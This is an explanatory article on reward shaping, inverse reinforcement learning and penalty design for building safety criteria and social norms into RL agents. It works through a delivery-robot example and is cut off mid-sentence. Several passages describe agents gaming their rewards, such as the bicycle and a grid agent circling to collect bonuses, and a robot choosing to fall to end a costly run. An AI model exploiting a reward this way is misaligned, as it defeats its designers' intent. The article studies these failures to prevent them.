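# Reward shaping and inverse reinforcement learning for building safety criteria and social norms into agent objectives

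## Rewards, policies, safety criteria and norms: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and a designer writes the rule that produces it, called the reward function. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that makes the total reward large. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that sequential decision making relies on the user to define a reward that encourages the behaviour they want. Anyone who wants the agent to avoid collisions, or to observe ordinary manners around people, therefore has to build that requirement into the reward function or set a separate limit on the agent.

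Reward shaping means adding extra terms to a reward function to guide the agent. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the recorded behaviour of people or other experts. Both use a small amount of mathematics, and one example can illustrate nearly all of it.

### A robot with a parcel

A robot in an office building has a parcel to deliver. It loses 1 point for every step and gains 20 for delivery, with no discount on later rewards. The robot starts at a fork. The short route passes between two people talking. The long route goes around the block and disturbs nobody. The robot can also decline the job, which ends the run immediately. The reward function contains nothing about the two people.

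| Choice at the fork | Steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, between the two people | 4 | 20 − 4 = 16 |
| Long route | 8 | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

### The Markov decision process

The standard model of a problem like this is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little write it as a tuple of six elements, $\langle S, A, p, r, \iota, \gamma \rangle$. The robot example includes all six.

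$S$ is the set of states. A state describes where the robot is at a given moment, whether it still has the parcel, and whether people are talking in the short corridor. $A$ is the set of actions. The robot has three actions at the fork (short, long, decline) and only "forward" further along.

The transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For this robot, "forward" always works. If the floor were wet and the wheels slipped one time in ten, "forward" would reach the next cell with probability 0.9, and the short route would take 4/0.9, or about 4.4, steps on average.

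The reward function $r(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to each transition: −1 for an ordinary step, 19 for the step that completes a delivery (20 minus the usual 1), and 0 for declining. The distribution $\iota$ gives the probability of each starting state, and the robot always starts at the fork. A reward that arrives $k$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is greater than 0 and at most 1.

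The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything in the past that matters. Norms can depend on the past. For example, whether walking out of a shop with a lettuce is theft depends on whether the shopper has paid for it, and a state that records only the shopper's position can't distinguish the two cases.

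The return is the total reward over one run, discounted if the problem calls for it. The robot has $\gamma = 1$, so its returns are the plain sums in the table. The discount is part of the objective and affects how the routes compare. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the short route would return about 11.1 and the long, polite route about 3.9, so the gap between them would grow from 4 points to more than 7.

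A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, for instance "take the short route, then keep going". Its value function gives the return to expect from each state onwards:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Under that policy, the fork has value 16. The cell two steps down the short corridor has value 18, because only two steps remain.

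An optimal policy has the highest expected return. In a problem this small one can find it by working backwards from the delivery. One step into the short corridor the robot has 3 steps to go and a value of 17; one step into the long corridor it has 7 to go and a value of 13. At the fork, then,

$$v_*(\text{fork}) = \max(-1 + 17,\; -1 + 13,\; 0) = 16$$

and the robot walks between the two people.

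### Goals, safety criteria and norms

Most people would say the robot has done something slightly wrong. It helps to specify what kind of wrong, because designers have several kinds of requirements for such a machine and tend to write them all in the same place.

The task goal is what the run is meant to achieve, which here is delivering the parcel to its recipient. A goal can be met to different degrees. For example, a late delivery is worse than a prompt one, and the step cost expresses this quite well.

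A safety criterion is a condition on physical outcomes, such as "no collision", which a bumper sensor can check. It doesn't depend on local custom, and it applies even in a building with no people in it.

A social norm is an obligation, permission or prohibition that a group accepts, often with exceptions. One example is "Do not walk between two people talking." A robot that breaks this norm hurts nobody, but in Scheutz and Little's account it draws blame and possibly sanctions from other members of the community. People tolerate the interruption if there is no other way through, and they don't mind it during a fire alarm. A robot that ignores these exceptions has misunderstood the norm.

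In practice, safety criteria and social norms overlap. Scheutz and Little use a simulated supermarket in which twelve monitoring routines check shoppers' actions for what the two researchers call norm violations. These include running into a wall, a shelf or another shopper, coming too close to another shopper, putting food back on the wrong shelf, and leaving without paying. Standing too long at the exit also counts, which is usually bad manners but occasionally a hazard. In one experiment, an agent had to find its way to the shopping baskets. It received −1 per step, +1000 for arriving and −50 for every violation, whichever routine flagged it. A uniform penalty is convenient for training, but it treats bumping into a shelf and intruding on somebody's personal space as equally serious, and few shoppers would agree.

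Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to be true. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that, if the hypothesis holds, a reward function can encode only goals that rule out incomparable and incommensurable outcomes, a limit that matters for safety.

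A building manager might think that no number of delivered parcels makes up for one injured visitor. Any finite penalty for an injury sets an exchange rate between injuries and parcels, and she rejects every such rate because she considers the two incommensurable. Her view is better expressed as a constraint, which is a limit or ban separate from the reward. By contrast, most people would accept some exchange rate for the norm about conversations, and the only problem is that nobody has written one down.

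### What the reward function leaves out

The reason an optimiser ignores whatever the reward omits is visible in the arithmetic of training. Q-learning, the method that Scheutz and Little use, keeps a table of estimates $q(s, a)$, each one a guess at the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it corrects one entry:

$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a)\right]$$

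The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves an entry. Suppose the robot's table starts at zero and $\alpha = 0.5$. The first time the robot takes the last step of the short route, it receives 19, and the entry for that step rises from 0 to 9.5. The second time, the entry rises to 14.25, and with further visits it approaches 19. The corrections spread back to earlier steps, and if the robot keeps trying every option, the entries at the fork settle at 16, 12 and 0.

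The state includes the two people, so the robot could in principle learn to act differently when they are there. But this calculation doesn't account for them, because $r$ has the same value with or without them and is the only term in the rule that represents how good or bad an outcome is.

When a reward omits a concern that conflicts with a rewarded one, an optimal policy gives up the omitted concern for even the smallest gain in the other. If both routes took 6 steps, the robot would have no reason to prefer either and might spare the people by luck. If the route between the people were one step shorter, the robot would always take it.

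People can still affect the robot's choice indirectly. Suppose the two talkers get annoyed and block the way, so that the short route takes 5 extra steps. Its return drops to 11, below the long route's 12, and the robot starts going around. The robot has learned that the corridor is slow, although its behaviour may look like good manners. Once people get into the habit of jumping aside, it will go back to walking between them.

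For the full supermarket shopping trip, Scheutz and Little describe a reward of 100 for each completed subtask and −1 otherwise, with no penalty for norm violations. An agent learning one fixed shopping list from scratch could commit more than 50 violations in an early episode. Many of these were probably accidental, since an untrained agent moves almost at random, but this reward would train them away only where they also took extra time. Penalizing violations helps but doesn't guarantee compliance. Scheutz and Little report that a learner with violation penalties in its reward broke norms during training and continued to break some afterwards.

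Reward misspecification is the usual name for a difference between the reward function and what its designers want. The delivery robot is a mild case. It brings the parcel by the quickest way, as its designers asked, so this is not reward hacking, in which an agent gains high reward in a way that defeats the reward function's purpose.

### Where an objective comes from

To correct the robot's behavior, a designer can add a penalty to its reward for passing between people in conversation. Or the designer can record how people in the building walk around conversations and have a program infer what reward would explain it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, call these approaches top-down and bottom-up and place existing methods on a continuum between them.

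Written rules directly express the principle behind them, and outsiders can inspect them, but they are hard to get right. Tennant and colleagues point out that nobody has a general definition of "harm" that a robot could apply, that rules contradict one another in complicated situations, and that people hold preferences they have never put into words. Learning from behaviour can pick up some of those unspoken preferences and adapt as habits change, but it needs a lot of data, and bad data can corrupt it. Tennant and colleagues favour mixtures of the two. In a sense, learned rewards are usually mixtures already, because somebody has to choose the features they rely on, which are measured properties such as the distance to the nearest person.

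Scheutz and Little criticize the bottom-up approach more strongly, because an agent that has only learned a reward function cannot justify an action by citing explicit norms. They also ran an IRL method on the basket-finding task, a grid of 437 cells, and it took about 50 hours. One implementation on one task is too little to judge the whole approach by. The reward function it recovered is more telling. They describe a reward of 1000 at the basket and a penalty of 1 per step, close to the original, and mention no penalty for violations.

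The designer's side of this history begins with B. F. Skinner, an American psychologist who had studied for years how food rewards change what animals do. His apparatus had always delivered the food. According to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), he first shaped behavior by hand in 1943, when he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl in a Minneapolis flour mill. They rewarded closer and closer approximations to the swipe they wanted. The word "shaping" first appeared in print in 1951, in Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals". Zoos now use the technique to get blood samples from chimpanzees and grizzly bears, according to *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*.

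In an early demonstration of shaping in 1952, Skinner took up a magazine's challenge to teach a Dalmatian to run up a wall. He taped horizontal stripes to the wall to judge the height of each jump, rewarded higher and higher jumps, and had the dog running up the wall within twenty minutes. In *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Peterson examines the photographs and suspects that the dog was partly jumping at the stripes. Designers of reward functions may find this familiar, since the dog seems to have treated the trainer's measuring marks as a target.

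Robot researchers adopted the term "shaping" in the 1990s. In 1994, Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti wrote about "robot shaping", in which a training program takes the role of the animal trainer. Skinner changed what earned food as the pigeon improved, but reward shaping now mostly means a term that the designer adds to the reward function. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described potential-based shaping, a family of such terms that leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

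Russell had posed the reverse problem a year earlier, which is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. He and Ng published algorithms for this in 2000. They had to deal with the fact that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a function that gives the same reward for everything fits any behaviour.

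### The order of the work

The designer of the corridor robot first chooses the form of the requirement. It could be a negative reward for passing between people in conversation, a limit on how often that may happen, or a ban on using the corridor while they stand there. The choice matters because, under a ban, the robot must decline the task if people are talking in both corridors.

The designer must then choose the amount of a negative reward or the threshold for a limit. Either can be too lenient to change the route or so strict that the parcel never arrives.

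Some of the requirement can't be written down, such as how much distance is polite to keep or when a pause in a conversation means it has ended. For that, the designer uses demonstrations, which are recorded runs of people doing the task. Testing comes last, and the designer often has to revise an earlier choice afterward, because much reward design in practice is still informal trial and error.

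## Adding expert hints without changing which behaviour is best

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were using reinforcement learning to teach a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. An agent rewarded only on arrival may never discover the reward, so they added another for driving towards the goal, but no penalty for driving away from it. According to an account quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected reward on the part of each circle where it was heading towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

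Klassen's lecture slides reduce the bicycle problem to a line of four positions with the goal at the end. Each ordinary step loses 1 point, reaching the goal gains 100, and later rewards are not discounted. If a bonus of 3 points is added for each step towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back still loses 1. The bicycle then gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever as long as it never reaches the goal.

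Subtracting 3 points for each step back fixes this. Going forward and back then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as two wasted steps earn without the hint.

### The potential-based form

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general method. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

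$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

and the agent trains on $r + F$ instead of $r$. On Klassen's line the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, so a step forward gains 3 and a step back loses 3.

Over a run of $N$ steps nearly all of these terms cancel, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

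Only the two ends of the run are left. This gives a quick test for undiscounted problems. If the bonuses around any closed loop don't add up to zero, the bonus is not potential-based. The bicycle's uncorrected bonus adds up to 3 over the loop.

The theorem of Ng and colleagues is that if $F$ has this form, every optimal policy for the shaped reward is also optimal for the original reward, and vice versa. The proof, as Klassen presents it, takes a few lines. Let $q_*(s,a)$ be the true expected return that the Q-learning entry $q(s,a)$ estimates. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that return into the next reward and the best that can follow:

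$$q_*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\max_{a'} q_*(s',a')\right]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides. Inside the expectation, add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and take it away again. The copy with the minus sign can move inside the maximum, because $\Phi(s')$ is the same whichever action $a'$ the agent takes next:

$$q_*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(q_*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\right]$$

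Now write $\hat q(s,a)$ for $q_*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ and recognise $F$ in the middle:

$$\hat q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[r(s,a,s') + F(s,a,s') + \gamma\max_{a'}\hat q(s',a')\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. With a discount factor below 1 it has a single solution, so $\hat q$ must be the shaped problem's optimal value. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the same.

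In the undiscounted case, Klassen assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state, and the formula for the shift holds if that state has potential zero. The same shift applies to any fixed policy, not just the optimal one, so a policy that was 4 points short of the best from some state is still 4 points short after shaping.

Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential-based form is necessary when the designer has no further knowledge of the problem. Apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive linear transformation, any other change may then make a suboptimal policy look best. In a known environment, many other terms are harmless. For example, a 3-point penalty on the delivery robot's short route lowers that route's return from 16 to 13, which still beats the long route's 12. No potential can produce this penalty, because it lowers the return of one route and not the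 other, yet the robot's choice stays the same. A 5-point penalty would change the choice, and a designer who wants good manners needs a penalty like that. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that every non-trivial environment admits shaping terms that preserve the optimal policies but that no potential of the usual kind can express.

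The theorem also creates a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, because an observer can't tell from a person's optimal behaviour whether they are following $r$ or $r + F$.

### What the theorem means for safety

Suppose the building manager wants to keep the robot away from the two people talking, and somebody suggests a potential. She gives the cell between the speakers a potential of −100 and every other cell 10, with zero for the end of the run. The short route now looks like this:

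| Step of the short route | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork to first cell | −1 | 10 − 10 = 0 | −1 |
| First cell to the cell between the speakers | −1 | −100 − 10 = −110 | −111 |
| Cell between the speakers to third cell | −1 | 10 + 100 = 110 | 109 |
| Third cell to delivery | 19 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 9 |
| Whole route | 16 | −10 | 6 |

The robot loses 110 points on its way in and gets them back on its way out. The long route returns 12 − 10 = 2 and declining returns −10. Shaping changes every option's return by $-\Phi(\text{fork})$, so the short route still leads by 4, and would do so even if the potential between the speakers were minus a million. Because potential-based shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best, it can't add a safety criterion that the reward lacks.

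The manager's potential does alter what happens during training. If the Q-learning robot starts with its table at zero and a learning rate of 0.5, its entry for the short route at the fork drops to about −43 after three trips between the speakers, because the updates carry the 110-point loss back to the fork before they carry the refund. A robot that mostly picks the option with the highest estimate will now go around, and will take the short route only when it explores. Each exploratory trip carries the refund further back. After the eleventh trip the entry is 2.07, just above the 2 points that the long route is worth, and it then climbs towards 6, so more training removes the error in the estimates that had made the robot polite.

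In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora explains why the effect wears off. He proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose table starts from the potential's values. The two learners behave identically for a broad class of action-selection methods. So the manager has, in effect, set the robot's initial guess for the cell between the speakers to −100. This guess can spare people some interruptions early on, which may be useful if the robot trains in a real corridor, but the robot corrects it by walking between people.

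A hint can also make early behaviour worse. For example, the potential could be the true optimal value of each cell: 16 at the fork, 17, 18 and 19 along the short corridor, and 13 at the start of the long one. The first step into the short corridor then has a shaped reward of −1 + 17 − 16 = 0, the first step towards the long route has −1 + 13 − 16 = −4, and declining has −16. The robot can rank these options correctly after trying each once. The hint is perfect for deliveries, but it makes the robot settle on the impolite route almost at once.

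Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, reasonably call their reward shaping "correct" because it preserves the optimal policy. But "correct" or "safe" shaping in this sense means only that the hint won't corrupt the objective. If the original objective permits harm, the shaped one does too.

### Where the potential comes from

Klassen points out that the optimal value function would be the ideal potential, since the shaped values would then all be zero and learning would be easy. Designers estimate this function, because they would not need to train the agent if they already had it.

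Distance is the simplest estimate. One experiment Klassen describes uses a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal makes roughly 0.8 cells of progress per step, so the potential is minus the number of cells to the goal divided by 0.8. A cell 8 moves away gets a potential of −10. The experiments also included half that potential, which is a sensible check because a designer's estimate will usually be off.

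Subgoals work similarly. In another grid the agent must collect four flags in order before going to the goal. If $n$ is the number of flags it has collected and $t$ a rough guess at the steps for the whole job, the potential is

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

With $t = 50$ the agent starts at −45 and gains 10 for every flag. The state has to record which flags the agent already holds. Otherwise the agent could collect the same bonus twice, which is the same problem as in the bicycle example.

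Expert advice is often more about actions than states, such as "at this fork, go around". Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended the method to such advice in 2003 with a potential $\Phi(s,a)$ that also depends on the action. The shift can then differ between actions in the same state, so the proof above no longer holds. To keep the best behaviour unchanged, the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back to its estimates when it chooses an action. Suppose the advice gives the long route a potential of 10 at the fork and everything else zero. All table entries start at zero, so adding the potential gives the long route a score of 10 and the robot tries it first. After enough exploration, the entries settle at 16 for the short route and 2 for the long one. Adding back the 10 gives the correct values, 16 and 12. Without this correction, the robot would rate the long route 14 points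 worse than the short one, even though the adviser recommended it.

Demonstrations can supply the same kind of potential. In 2015, Tim Brys and colleagues proposed giving an action a higher potential the closer the current state is to one in which the demonstrator took that action. An agent with this potential starts by roughly copying the demonstrator, then improves on that behaviour where other actions earn more reward, so poor demonstrations do no permanent harm.

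This is the opposite of what a designer wants for manners. If people in the building demonstrate the delivery and always walk around conversations, the robot will do the same at first. Later it will learn that walking around them earns it 4 fewer points, and it will stop. To make the courtesy last, the designer has to put it in the reward or a constraint instead of relying on demonstrations.

Berducci and Grosu build a potential from a ranked list of requirements using HPRS, a method from earlier work. In their example, a cart balances a pole and has to pass under a hanging obstacle to reach a target. The pole must never fall or hit the obstacle, the cart must stay on its track and reach the target in time, and the pole should stay near vertical as often as possible. These requirements conflict because a perfectly upright pole hits the obstacle. Safety ranks first, reaching the target second,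 and comfort, which here means keeping the pole near vertical, last.

Each requirement $\varphi$ gets a score $r(\varphi,s)$ between 0 and 1, which is 1 when the state satisfies it. The potential multiplies each score by the scores of the more important requirements and adds up the results:

$$\Psi(s) = \sum_{\varphi}\Big(\prod_{\varphi' \prec \varphi} r(\varphi',s)\Big)\, r(\varphi,s)$$

Here $\varphi' \prec \varphi$ means $\varphi'$ ranks above $\varphi$. With one target score of 0.75 and one comfort score of 0.5, the potential is 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.125. If the cart is far from the target and its target score is only 0.2, comfort adds just 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the agent has little to gain from balancing well there.

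Berducci and Grosu leave the safety requirements out of this sum. Each requirement has its own cost, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and a limit on the expected total. Given the theorem, safety has to be handled through such constraints. Their treatment of comfort is harder to defend. Their original reward covers only the target and the costs cover only safety, so comfort appears only in the potential. By their own corollary, the optimal policies are then the same with or without it. A cart trained this way may learn to ride smoothly, but its objective does not require it to.

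### Reward code written by language models

Much practical shaping ignores potentials and gives bonuses for things that look like progress. Language models now write much of this reward code. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024, had a language model write reward functions as programs and ran an evolutionary search over hundreds of candidates in a fast simulator. It showed that this approach could work, but this kind of search gives little information about why the discarded candidates were bad.

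In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied failures of LLM reward design in small grid worlds where the agent gets a reward only at the end, for instance after finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the shaping code. In the refined condition, the model could revise its code up to three times after short training runs, with feedback on what had gone wrong. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

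| Task | No shaping | One attempt by the model | After refinement | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The hints made a very large difference on the tasks with keys and doors. On LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, a single attempt by the model left the agent worse off than no shaping, although results varied a lot from run to run. The model's most damaging mistake was similar to the one Randløv and Alstrøm described. One program for DoorKey gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step, so the agent learned to walk in circles to collect it and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes. The loop test described earlier would have detected this problem before training.

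Other programs misread the interface, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. A few gave bonuses too small to matter.

Wang and colleagues had a program check for shaped reward above 0.5 combined with success below 20%, the pattern that circling produces. The check raises false alarms. When they removed it in a smaller repeat with three runs per task, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. Much of the benefit of refinement also seems to come from warning the model about common mistakes rather than from diagnosing the particular program. Success on KeyCorridor was 11.5% with only scores as feedback, 70.7% with a fixed list of typical failures, and 86.7% with the full diagnosis, though the last difference could be due to chance. In a stricter comparison, the single attempt got the same list and a complete description of the interface. Across three language models,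 including Claude Opus 5, and two tasks, none of the six differences between refinement and a single attempt was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

None of this code has the potential-based form, and Wang and colleagues say that it carries no guarantee about the optimal policy. A designer could instead ask the language model for $\Phi(s)$ and compute the difference in ordinary code. The agent would then gain nothing from circling in the long run unless the original reward already favoured it. This would not guarantee that the agent learns as quickly.

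### Limits of the guarantee

In practice, the guarantee is easily lost at the end of a run. Suppose the only open corridor is so long that a delivery takes 30 steps. The delivery returns 20 − 30 = −10, so the robot should decline. Now a designer gives the delivered state a potential of 20, because it is the most promising state, and leaves the fork and the declined state at zero. The delivery's shaped return becomes 10, and the robot sets off. Because the two endings have different potentials, shaping no longer shifts the return of every choice by the same amount. Runs that stop at a time limit have the same problem, since the robot keeps the potential of whatever state it is in when time runs out. Marek Grześ worked out the finite case in 2017, and the usual remedy is to set the potential to zero at the end of every run, however it ends.

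Researchers have also tried to turn arbitrary bonuses into potentials. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that learns a changing, action-dependent potential whose differences reproduce any bonus an expert gives. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy. For example, an expert might give the robot a bonus of 5 points for choosing the long route. If the shaping term reproduces that bonus faithfully, the long route returns 17 against 16, so the optimum has changed. The robot could add the potential back when it chooses, as with action advice, but that cancels the 5 points and removes the expert's preference. Behboudian and colleagues instead proposed fading the bonus out, so that the last part of training uses only the original reward.

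The same difficulty comes up with novelty bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with such a bonus tend to seek out risky situations, a habit researchers named "dancing with skulls". Some methods protect the optimum by subtracting the accumulated bonus at the end of the episode. Forbes and colleagues tested these methods and the fading one on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and none did better than the unprotected bonus. Their own method changes the bonus only where it would reverse the agent's preference between actions, and they report that it beats the unprotected bonus. However, it identifies these cases using the agent's current value estimates, which are poor early in training.

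Even where the theorem applies, it describes optimal policies, and a training run may stop well short of one. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, trained one policy for the task and a backup policy for avoiding violations, which takes over when an action looks too risky. They shaped the backup policy's cost using a 22-state automaton that tracks how close the agent is to breaking a safety rule. When the potentials came from an automatic calculation of how near each automaton state is to a violation, learning became slightly unstable and ended at a suboptimal policy. When the potential was instead the number of steps back to the automaton's starting state, learning was steadier and reached the optimum.

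Goodall and Belardinelli ran the same comparison on a simpler learner that subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from its reward. With the automatic potentials, it learned a policy that was as safe as possible but earned no reward, while with the step-counting potentials it improved on both safety and reward. These results come from a single grid world, so they are weak evidence for preferring step counts in general. The step-counting scheme also assigns an infinite value to violation states, and the theorem covers only finite potentials, so its success may come partly from a penalty that the agent never recovers.

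## Penalising a known hazard: how large a penalty, and when to use a limit instead

Potential-based shaping gives back any points it takes away, so it can't make the delivery robot go around the two people. A plain penalty can, because the robot never gets the points back. Suppose the robot loses $p$ points each time it passes between them. The short route then earns $16 - p$ points and the long one earns 12, so the robot takes the long route if $p$ is greater than 4.

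The robot loses 1 point per step, so the penalty weight is also the largest number of extra steps it will take to avoid interrupting one conversation. Thinking of the weight as a detour is probably the easiest way to choose it, because the building manager can decide whether a robot should take 5 extra steps to avoid an interruption even if she has no idea how many points to deduct for one.

Harm that happens only sometimes needs a larger penalty. Suppose the two people don't mind the robot passing, but on 1% of crossings it runs over somebody's foot, and the penalty applies only then. A crossing now costs $0.01p$ on average. The robot goes around when this is more than 4 points, so $p$ must exceed 400. In general,

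$$p > \frac{\text{return lost by avoiding the hazard}}{\text{reduction in the probability of harm}}$$

The robot crosses on every delivery if the penalty is below the threshold and never crosses if it is above. If the true rate is 0.5%, the threshold is 800, so a robot with a penalty of 500 always crosses. Solving the same formula for the probability gives the crash rate that a published driving reward permits, which is a useful way to test the reward.

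A penalty that suits one layout of the building may not suit another. Suppose building work stretches the long route to 30 steps, so that it returns −10:

| Penalty for each crossing | Short route | Long route | Decline | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | −10 | 0 | Cross |
| 5 | 11 | −10 | 0 | Cross |
| 400 | −384 | −10 | 0 | Decline |

With a penalty of 5, the robot crosses, which most people would accept when the only alternative is that long. With a penalty of 400, it does not do the job. Any penalty between 4 and 16 gives sensible behaviour in both layouts. If a designer takes the 400 from the foot example, where it applied to one crossing in a hundred, and applies it to every crossing, the same number becomes a penalty a hundred times stronger.

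### Symptoms of a wrong penalty

When the penalty is too small, the agent earns a higher return by committing violations than by avoiding them, so the violation count levels off above zero while the return stays high. Exploration also causes violations, so the designer should count them with exploration switched off. She can then double the penalty, and if the count doesn't change, the penalty is still too small.

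Step costs can make things worse by giving the agent a reason to end the run. Suppose only the 30-step corridor is open, the robot may not decline, and there is a staircase one step from the fork. Falling down it ends the run with a penalty of 5. The fall returns −1 − 5 = −6 and the delivery returns −10, so the robot chooses to fall. The penalty for falling must exceed 9 for delivery to have the higher return. Unusually short episodes are a sign of this problem.

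When the penalty is too large, the agent may refuse to act, as the robot did at 400. It may also learn slowly, especially if the harm is rare. With a 1% chance of harm and a penalty of 500, the robot's short route is worth 16 − 5 = 11 on average, just below the long route's 12. Suppose each trip is a single Q-learning update with a learning rate of 0.5. One accident drops the estimate for the short route from 16 to −234. Each crossing without an accident then halves the distance back to 16, and after six of them the estimate is 12.1, so the robot prefers the short route again. A much smaller learning rate would make the estimate depend less on the most recent crossings, but the robot would then need thousands of them. Even 100 crossings have a 37% chance of including no accident.

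Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, describe the same trade-off, in which a penalty that is too small can leave the agent unsafe and one that is too large can lengthen training. They varied the penalty in a small chain of states and looked at how often the optimal policy failed.

### A penalty that works for every task

The 400-point threshold depends on the gap between two particular routes. A designer might prefer one penalty that works for any job the robot could be given in the same building. Nangue Tasse and colleagues call the smallest such penalty the Minmax penalty. Under it, optimal policies make the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as the environment allows, whatever the task rewards are. In this theory, reaching an unsafe state always ends the run.

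Two properties of the environment bound the Minmax penalty. The diameter $D$ is the longest time, in expected steps, that a run can take to end. The controllability $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. It is the smallest non-zero difference that switching between two non-random policies can make to the probability of ending in an unsafe state. If task rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, any reward for unsafe states below

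$$\bar{R} = (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

is sufficient. The reason is that a policy that takes more risk than necessary takes at least $C$ more. It therefore loses more than $C$ times the size of $\bar R$, which is $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$. But the most that one run can gain over another is the best reward instead of the worst on each of $D$ steps, which is the same amount. The extra risk can never pay for itself.

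For the robot with a 1% chance of harm, $C = 0.01$, $D = 8$ and the rewards run from −1 to 19, so the bound is −20 × 8/0.01 = −16,000. Its actual job needs a penalty of only about 383, which is less than 400 because an accident now also ends the run and loses the delivery. The bound is much larger because it has to cover the worst job on the same map. If every step in the short corridor earned 19 points and every safe choice only lost points, the penalty would have to be about 7,643.

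The 2023 version of the theorem also stated the converse, that any penalty weaker than the bound leaves the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task rewards are. The robot is a counterexample, since a penalty of 500 is far weaker than the bound of 16,000 but still makes it go around the hazard. The 2024 version drops the exact threshold. It gives lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty and states that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so an efficient method that works in every environment is very unlikely to exist.

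In practice the agent estimates a penalty while it learns. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, have the agent track the lowest and highest state values it has estimated and use the difference as its penalty. The rule adds nothing to tune and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and they report that it produced safe policies in simulated control tasks.

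But the rule looks too weak for the delivery robot. The robot's state values lie between 0 and 19, so with accurate estimates the rule gives a penalty of at most 19, when the robot needs one of 383. The rule has no term that grows as the harm becomes rarer, whereas the bound above divides by $C$. The rule is probably better suited to hazards that a careless policy hits often.

### When the harm comes later

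Delay also weakens a penalty if the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose the robot turns onto a ramp that is too steep for its brakes. Whatever it does next, it will crash at the bottom. The penalty for the crash has to deter the turn, which happens several steps earlier.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) sets out the basic comparison. In its framework, an agent that fails stays in the failed state and receives $-K$ on every later step. An unsafe action leads to failure within $H$ steps, so at best it earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-K$ from then on. A safe action earns at worst $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe action is better if

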